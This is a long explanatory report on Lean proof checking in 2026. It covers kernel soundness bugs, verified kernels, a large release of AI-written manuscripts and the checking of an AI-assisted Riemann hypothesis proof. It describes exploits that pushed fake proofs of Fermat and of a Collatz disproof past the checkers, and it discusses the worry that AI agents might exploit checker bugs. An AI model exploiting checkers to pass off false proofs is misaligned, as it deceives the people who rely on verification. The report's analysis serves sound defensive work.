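Some proofs need long calculations, which the kernel does slowly because it carries out every step as a logical inference. The Flyspeck team accepted a slowdown of roughly 500 times to keep its arithmetic inside HOL Light. Lean's `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation, runs it quickly and records the answer as a new axiom. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the reader also has to trust Lean's compiler and the fast versions of any functions that the calculation uses.

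Lean defines some functions twice, once in its logic and once as fast compiled code, and the two definitions can disagree. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found such a case while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the bug, which was in a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. This made it possible to prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The company used the bug to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

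Lean's editor put its usual blue check marks beside this proof, as designed, because the marks don't show which axioms a proof uses. The kernel had also worked correctly, deducing a false theorem from a false axiom. `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, with `native_decide` in its name, so anyone who ran that command would have been warned. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor fixed the rest five days later.

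The Lean Language Reference says that the blue marks are enough in everyday use, when everyone involved is trying to write a valid proof. It recommends Comparator for proofs that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a Lean file can define its own notation and even change what the word `theorem` does, so a familiar-looking line can mean something else. Comparator avoids this problem by comparing exported data instead of the text on the screen.

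### Two ways to protect a kernel

In HOL Light and Isabelle, "theorem" is a protected kind of data that only a few functions can create. Each function applies one rule of logic. For instance, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can call the functions in any order but can't make a theorem without them, because the programming language forbids it. Robin Milner designed the language ML in the 1970s for this purpose. Once a function has produced a theorem, the system can discard the steps that led to it, which saves a lot of memory.

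Lean and Rocq store the steps of a proof. A tactic writes out a complete deduction as data, which the kernel then checks. This takes much more memory, but the deduction can also be checked by a different program, written by another programmer and run on another computer. HOL Light users can also record the steps and replay them elsewhere, as Mark Adams did for Flyspeck, but Lean stores them by default.

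Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the systems with stored proofs have worse kernels, because they build too much into the part that everyone has to trust. For example, the even numbers are the smallest collection that contains 0 and that contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. If you declare this definition in Lean, the kernel itself generates the rule that anything true of 0, and true of n + 2 whenever it is true of n, is true of every even number.

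In Isabelle, code outside the kernel defines the even numbers as those that belong to every collection with the two properties, and proves the rule from that definition. This takes the system's builders much more work, but a bug in that code makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem. In a system whose kernel generates the rule itself, a bug in the generator can make the kernel accept a false rule.

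Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, defends stored proofs because they separate the checker from everything else. A malicious proof can run programs during compilation that might tamper with the computer's memory, but those programs cannot tamper with a kernel that reads the stored proof in its own process.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

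On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which should be impossible to prove in Lean. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

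The flaw was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are types defined using another type that contains them. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the conversion dropped any piece of information that the definition carried but its data never used, so the kernel never checked that piece. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and deduce `False` from it.

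Nobody could have done this by accident in an ordinary proof, because the part of Lean that reads what users type would have rejected the expression. Kumar's file instead ran a small program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura therefore calls the flaw a programming mistake rather than a hole in Lean's logic. It was still serious because, according to the Lean (2026) release notes, the exploit worked even against people who used Comparator.

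Nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. It checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and a fix existed about a week before the Lean bug came to light, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof was from before the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda.

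The LessWrong post says Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch a company. The company uses Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote and that has a formal proof of correctness. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

In a commentary published on 30 July, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case yours breaks down, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He also thought the kernel's size was to blame. In Rocq, too, several bugs had come from features built into the kernel. He advised anyone who cares most about correctness to use HOL Light, HOL4 (a related system) or Candle, and acknowledged that Isabelle had also had bugs.

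De Moura published a postmortem two days later and drew nearly the opposite conclusion about independent checkers. The false proof had needed different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had meanwhile used a cybersecurity AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and Nanoda caught all of them.

That is good evidence against Paulson's doubts about independent checkers, although Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had yet used these to pass off a false theorem. Paulson's complaint about the kernel's size is more convincing, because nested types are the sort of feature that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel, and Lean's developers have since begun simplifying their kernel.

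### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each accept one in every 1,000 bad proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

If half of each checker's mistakes come from something the two share, such as copied code or a common misreading of the rules, about one bad proof in 2,000 gets past both. Unrelated mistakes add only about one in 4 million. The second checker therefore only halves the risk, whereas one whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would cut it a thousandfold. A third checker with the same shared weakness would barely reduce the risk further, but one whose mistakes were unrelated to the others' would reduce it to about one in 2 million, even if it was no more reliable than they were.

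The July bug also affected Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker, because he had adapted that part from the official kernel's code. Rechecking a proof with the same kernel helps even less than using a checker that shares some of its code. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another bug, since fixed, that made the official kernel generate a faulty reasoning rule for a type. When the kernel rechecked the exported proof, it generated the same faulty rule and accepted the proof again. Checkers that derived the rule independently rejected the proof.

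These calculations assume that bad proofs turn up more or less at random, as honest mistakes do. They are of little use for estimating the risk from someone who is deliberately trying to get a bad proof accepted, because that person needs only one that passes every checker. Independent checkers still make this harder, since the person has to find a weakness in each one, all unrepaired at the same time, and a single proof that exploits them all.

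AI systems have made it easier to search for bugs in proof checkers. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean (2026) fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not affect Comparator. Breitner writes that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers over many years, then a burst of them in 2026. Some people worry that an AI agent under pressure to produce a proof will look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way.

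The LessWrong post describes a $256 bet between its two writers about how long that will last. One expects that within a year of the post, an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds it faulty. The other, who writes code that extends Lean, expects experts to notice sooner, because such tricks need unusual code and Lean gives people many ways to inspect a suspicious definition. In the Collatz case, writing the hidden definition out as ordinary Lean code was enough to produce an error.

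### Kernels with a proof of their own

A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a proof of `False`. Carneiro had worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but by August 2026 it did not cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

On 30 July Breitner started on a different approach. He had Claude build a checker that would justify each of its steps inside a small, simple system for set theory. Any proof it accepted would have come with its own justification, though this would not have proved anything about the checker in general. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, and he abandoned it.

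Claude then wrote con-leche and proved it correct under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls it the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. The consistency proof interprets Lean's types as sets, and shows that any proof con-leche accepts is a member of the set for the statement it proves. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. The theorem covers every file that con-leche might accept, so it rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz bug. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

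Relying on con-leche still means trusting the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but the proof would have to run into that bug, and other checkers can examine it too. The compiler and runtime could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to let a faulty proof past both programs. Lean comes with both programs as well as Nanoda and lean4lean, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them.

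The theorem about con-leche has one last assumption, that the set theory behind the interpretation is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules out removing it, because a consistent system of rules that can handle basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Con-leche accepts Lean's own proofs, so if Lean could prove outright that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`, Lean would in effect have proved itself consistent.

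Nor would a system be more trustworthy if it did prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a program applies the rules correctly, and the bugs of 2026 were in how programs applied them. The remaining assumption is that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction in those axioms. If they found one, it would cast doubt on ordinary proofs on paper as well as Lean's.

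## Judging hundreds of AI-written proofs

Lean's kernels can only check proofs written in Lean. More than half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 had no Lean proof. They were written in ordinary mathematical prose by an AI model that the public could not use, and readers who wanted to rely on a manuscript had to work out how thoroughly it had already been checked.

### The release of 6 October

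The manuscripts deal with 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the problems and special cases of another 27 percent, and that about 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

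Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. On 12 November Xena still put the number of withdrawals at three.

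None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the Lean papers are more reliable. All three withdrawals come from one mistake, and a randomly chosen paper had a 58 percent chance of having no Lean code. A better reason to trust the Lean papers is that the kernel would have rejected a false step.

That reason applies only if the code proves the paper's theorem, and in about 38 of some 290 cases the code doesn't state that theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, in full generality. The Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. That leaves about 250 papers, roughly a third of the release. Buzzard wrote in November that even for these, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers or run the other tests he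 recommends, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The three withdrawals and 14 repairs include only the errors people found in the first few days, so they don't give an error rate. The number of problems the model tried is more useful. It attempted about 4,000 and claimed results on 372. If one in a hundred failed attempts ended in a wrong proof that looked right, about 37 of the claimed results, or one in ten, would be false, even though the model rarely made such a mistake. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies to any system that tries thousands of hard problems and reports its successes.

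Some results also depend on others in the release. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of OpenAI's papers presents a proof that the same is true for solutions in fractions, a famous open question. The proof is 62 pages long and uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Checking the 62 pages would therefore not be enough to confirm the theorem. If each of the three papers had a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be 73 percent.

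The best-supported result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The full hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Someone else has repeated the Lean check. Kakaes notes that the release contained two different proofs. The full Riemann hypothesis, later proved in November, immediately implies the weaker statement.

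### How people checked earlier announcements

In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. It had instead found solutions in already published papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, so a listed problem may already have been solved. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it isn't the same as proving a theorem.

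People were more careful the following January with Erdős problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording on the website was vague, and a user named Barreto first obtained a solution to one reading. Participants in the site's forum agreed that this was only a partial result and settled on the version Erdős probably meant. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and the AI system Aristotle supplied a Lean proof. Another participant later searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of either version, so it could not have been used to decide which one counted.

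OpenAI took a slower route in May 2026, when it privately sent a proof to outside mathematicians. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Drawing examples would not have confirmed this, because for a million points the extra factor n⁰·⁰¹⁴ is only about 1.2. Nine of the outside mathematicians, including Sawin, Bloom and Timothy Gowers, wrote a 19-page companion paper. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement of 1 August, which had 249 pages of prose covering ten results, and a Lean proof for each. A reader could check what the August proofs established by studying twelve formal statements. OpenAI's files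 gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had reviewed them and people had not.

Later in August Anthropic used both methods on one result. An employee had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the hypothesis were true. The previous record was 41.6 percent. According to Anthropic, copies of Claude looked for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Two mathematicians at the company studied the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean proof that passed Comparator.

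Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, two outside specialists, also examined the paper. Goldston had co-written some of the work that Claude built on, so he was well placed to judge what was new. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard praised the announcement for properly crediting earlier work. The November proof has since shown that all the zeros lie on the line.

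If OpenAI had found nine experts for each of the 372 problems in October, it would have needed more than 3,000 assignments. Even two referees per problem would have required 744. That is why people would like AI systems to do some of the refereeing.

### How well AI systems judge a proof in prose

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a trial called First Proof, publishing ten problems from their own research that they had solved but whose solutions they had not released. Google DeepMind ran two versions of its agent Aletheia on them (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). Before any person saw the results, an AI reviewer instructed to act as a strict journal referee read 13 candidate solutions. It rejected one, revised two and accepted the other ten as they were.

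Experts then read the 12 remaining proofs and accepted nine, though they were divided on one of those. Of the other three, one contained a critical error, one used a technical term in an outdated sense and so answered a different question, and one was inadequate. About a quarter of the reviewer's approvals were therefore wrong. The sample is tiny, and newer models are probably better, but the reviewer's instructions were about as strict as possible.

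The reviewer had marked Aletheia's proof as fixable and revised it, but missed the critical error. The Euler characteristic of a solid's surface is corners minus edges plus faces, as in Euler's formula for maps, and a cube's is 2. Matching every point of the cube's surface with the opposite point pairs off the corners, the edges and the faces, so each count is even and the total must be even too. Aletheia's proof used the same reasoning for shapes that may have infinitely many pieces. The Euler characteristic of these shapes is defined differently, and the pairing no longer guarantees that it is even.

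*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the same flawed proof to test an agent that checks one step at a time. Given the original text, the agent was likely to object wrongly to an assumption that specialists accept as a convention in this problem. The researchers therefore added the assumption to the text and cut a second argument that might have distracted the agent, which is help that a referee does not get.

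Five of the seven experts rated Aletheia's solution to Problem 8 correct, and two thought it incomplete. None of them found an error, but most thought parts of two steps were vague. They disagreed about whether a proof with those gaps was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Feng and colleagues had adopted.

Whether a proof passes can depend on the grading standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives its AI graders different rules for different tests. Under the olympiad rule, a missing argument that is not routine is a substantial error, but under the rule for First Proof problems, the same gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it. An AI grader's rate of agreement with experts therefore means little without the rule both followed.

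*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the more practical test that First Proof gave its referees for its second round, in June 2026. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and saw no need to check the correction. About 30 experts read 39 solutions to ten new problems, written by four AI systems. Together, the systems solved seven of the problems. The referees often complained that the solutions treated routine parts in great detail and then hurried through the hardest step, sometimes with the words "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

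The systems have improved since. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its agent solved six of the ten problems in the second round, compared with four for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. In the third round, in October, the same agent got nine right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The two rounds used different problems and scoring, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling them. In the third round, a wrong proof could lose points while a blank scored zero, which penalized systems for wasting a referee's time. One system, Siege, submitted only five solutions, and the referees still marked two as not correct.

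In many tests, grading a proof is easier than it would be for a new theorem. The prompts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) give the grader a correct solution and a marking scheme, neither of which exists for an open problem. Some tests check only the answer. *Continual Graph Memory* used a language model to compare its system's results with the published answers, and states that this is not a review of the proofs.

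Using several AI reviewers helps only if each of them has read the proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) documents a run in which an AI prover claimed that it had solved a problem and that a known bound was too weak. Both claims were wrong, and three AI reviewers appeared to reject the proof unanimously. Two had found real flaws, but the third had returned only a technical error, which the software stored as a rejection. Counting an error as a rejection can't let a bad proof through, but it can block a good one, and it makes agreement among the reviewers look stronger than it is.

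### What the Advisory Group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine unpaid mathematicians, including Gowers, Edward Witten and Ravi Vakil, who advise AI companies on releasing results. OpenAI first approached some of them about an external board, but they formed an independent group instead. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The group asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do and received over 600 replies.

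AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they do it anyway, the group says they should release any result that a mathematician fully understands in the usual way, through a preprint, a journal and talks.

The group wants the company to do the tedious work before it releases results that nobody understands yet. The company should search the literature, credit earlier ideas even if its model rediscovered them, and have the proofs rewritten as readable papers. It should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Proofs should come with Lean versions and Comparator challenge files as far as possible, and where they don't, the paper should say how much has been formalized. The company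 should also explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty its model failed to solve, a number needed for the estimate of 37 false results.

OpenAI did part of this a week later, publishing the number of attempts, estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it put the papers in its own GitHub repository, although the group had asked for one that records every change and that no AI company controls. OpenAI says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives, and it has promised to fund workshops on major AI results. The group wanted existing nonprofit institutions, not the companies, to decide where such money goes.

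The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its objection is about how mathematicians should work and doesn't affect which of the 722 papers are correct.

Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and took a more accommodating view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when Lean or an AI reviewer has approved them. That rule is hard to apply to a paper whose only author is a model.

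### An order for the checks

Someone judging a single AI-written paper can save work by searching the literature first. If the theorem is already in print, they can read the published proof, and if someone has published a counterexample, they can stop there. AI systems are good at this kind of search, as the Erdős episode showed by accident.

Next, the reader should compare the theorem in the paper with the original problem, and with the formal statement if there is one. This usually takes minutes for a well-known conjecture, but not always. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to more than 10,000 pages. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that matter to its statement, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions to the infinite families. He thinks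 the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a definition had produced the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A successful proof would not rule out extra entries, though, if the formal theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list.

If there is a Lean proof, the reader can then run Comparator on it with more than one kernel, preferably on a machine that holds nothing valuable in case the code is malicious. A reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true can stop there.

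Each remaining paper needs an expert, who should begin with the hardest step and the cited theorems, where First Proof's referees repeatedly found problems. It helps to run an AI reviewer first, because an expert can quickly confirm a specific error, but the AI's approval is only weak evidence that a proof is correct. Experts are scarce, so they should start with the papers that other papers use. In OpenAI's release, they could sensibly start with the two unconfirmed results that the theorem about equations in fractions depends on.

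## A verified proof nobody has read: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, but experts still have no complete paper from which to check the proof in the usual way. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Within about a day, other people had checked the code enough to be sure of the result.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function has trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Every other zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always 1/2.

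The hypothesis matters for prime numbers because each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. When x is 10²⁰, a zero with real part 1/2 contributes a wave on the scale of 10¹⁰, while a zero with real part 0.6 would contribute one a hundred times larger. So if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes stays as close as possible to a smooth estimate.

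### What Alpöge released

Alpöge says he worked with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Kakaes contrasts this work with OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. Alpöge instead steered Claude through many attempts, until Claude went further than he could follow. He admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

He had also tried to get Claude to write the proof in prose. The text was more than 250,000 pages long, about 25 times the length of the classification of finite simple groups, and he decided not to publish it. According to Maier, Thomas Bloom of the Erdős problems website said the length surprised him more than the claim did.

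The Lean archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it. These lead up to five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four statements that extend it to related functions.

The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation for it. The first readers of Masullo's draft had to judge it largely by reputation, but the checks on this proof would have given the same results whatever Alpöge's motives were.

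### The idea of the argument

Alpöge's note describes the argument only in fragments. He traces it to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where arithmetic uses only finitely many numbers. That version amounts to a limit on how many points a curve has. The method constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point, as (x − 3)¹⁰ has at 3. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. In a simplified case, if the degree is 1,000 and each point counts ten times, there are at most 100 points.

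The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate a repeated zero with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group into a symmetric function attached to another. The number of lifts in the chain grows like the square root of the length of a sum over primes, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand lifts.

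The chain helps to produce an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, explains how the hypothesis follows. The limit is slightly more than the square root of x, and it holds for every x from Y to Y¹·⁵, for arbitrarily large values of Y. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add a wave to the sum that grows like x⁰·⁶. Roughly speaking, the wave keeps swinging both up and down, so its upward swings would eventually exceed the limit. The weights are chosen so that the wave can't cancel out.

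Therefore no zero has a real part above 1/2. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image equally far to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. The project behind the guide isolated the step that derives the hypothesis from the limit, and two kernels accepted that step on its own. The proof of the limit uses Galois representations, Iwasawa theory and much else. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the argument "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

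### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions on his blog, Xena, to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Does it prove that formal statement? Does it pass only because of a bug in the kernel? The people who checked Alpöge's proof worked through the same questions.

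The main theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had examined that definition, including its treatment of the point s = 1, before anyone had a proof, so less work remained in checking the formal statement.

The other four theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, which replace the 1s at the top of the fractions in the zeta function with a repeating pattern. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ and so on. The zeros of this function affect how evenly primes divide between the sequences 1, 5, 9, 13 and 3, 7, 11, 15. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the Riemann hypothesis for all these functions, though some mathematicians use the name for larger families that Alpöge's theorems don't cover.

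Maier describes a consequence that also helps to confirm the definition. Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't involve the zeta function. For every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n must add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log(log n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,880. Lean users combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalization to prove Robin's inequality, and the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. Readers can understand the inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

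### Compiling the code

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The first check to finish, at 16:43 UTC on 20 November, compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code after him, according to Torres.

Compiling a proof this large takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a larger machine. By 21 November dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof, and all had obtained the same export, a single data file containing every step of the proof.

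Compiling proves little by itself, since a file full of "sorry" also compiles. Sutherland had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems, and the list contained only the three standard ones. Volunteers also searched the source for "sorry", new axioms and ways of getting around the kernel, and found none. The list of axioms is the better evidence, because a text search can miss things hidden in a Lean file.

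Volunteers rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, to rule out interference by malicious code. This build produced an identical export.

### Comparing the statements

None of these checks would have caught a proof that used an altered definition of the zeta function. Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

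Lean users also wrote a challenge file, and two separately written tools, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched it. The challenge contains 51,692 definitions and theorems, counting everything its statements depend on, compared with nearly 1.5 million in the full proof.

### Looking for a kernel bug

The kernels mattered more than usual here because some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's ordinary checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. This is legitimate, but the fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July had also skipped those checks.

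The table combines Sutherland's record for 20 November with Maier's account of the situation two days later.

| Checker | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Finished about 18:17 UTC, 20 November |
| Nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 19:05 UTC, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, on the export | Accepted | 21:19 UTC, after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
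| Lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | About 21:55 UTC |
| Con-ron, on the export | Accepted | By 22 November |
| Lean's official kernel, on the export | No verdict yet | Still running on the morning of 22 November |

Lean4lean at first stopped on five files because they needed more steps than its default limit allowed, and it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it contains a kind of definition they didn't support, though a newer version of con-leche does. In both cases the programs stopped without reaching a verdict, and they didn't find an error.

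Claude was more involved in the checking than the number of checkers suggests. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude had written con-leche under Joachim Breitner's supervision. But people relied on programs that anyone could rerun. Relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would have been a serious weakness. Other people wrote Lean's official kernel and nanoda. Sutherland published the export with a digital fingerprint so others could confirm they were checking the same file. Someone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run without compiling Alpöge's code.

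### The verdict and the unfinished runs

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, answering Buzzard's questions one by one. For the Dirichlet L-functions, readers can rely on the checks by Sutherland and by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, which covered all five theorems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his compilation, axiom list, kernel replay and nanoda run all finished without errors that day.

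The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier, describing the following morning, says that run was unfinished, as were the kernel stages of the Comparator run on the main proof. The discrepancy has little bearing on the theorem, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and several other kernels had accepted the whole export.

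Buzzard had been waiting for the Comparator run, but a much shorter proof of the same five theorems soon made that run less important. On 26 November Rubinstein reported that the shorter proof had passed Comparator in its strictest mode. The check took five hours and used six kernels, including Lean's own. Rubinstein ran it without Comparator's sandbox, which his computers don't allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

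### Two days against sixteen years

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture came 16 years after Hales and Ferguson announced the original proof, and specialists still disagree about Mochizuki's papers 14 years later. The Lean community was fully confident in the Riemann proof after about a day, and most of the checks were finished in two days.

The difference is partly because the time is counted from the announcement of each proof. Hales announced his proof before his team wrote out the details that a computer needed. Alpöge and Claude finished the equivalent work before their proof was announced, so outsiders only had to do the part that machines do quickly.

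Mochizuki's proof has never reached that stage, and years of argument have not settled the disputed step. Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand his own argument, but he convinced Lean's experts in a day because he had supplied every step and nobody needed him to explain any of them.

Buzzard's question about the formal statement was also unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis. When he wrote his post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay Institute prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. If an AI system proved that statement, the kernels might check the proof in hours, but people would probably need far longer to read the definitions.

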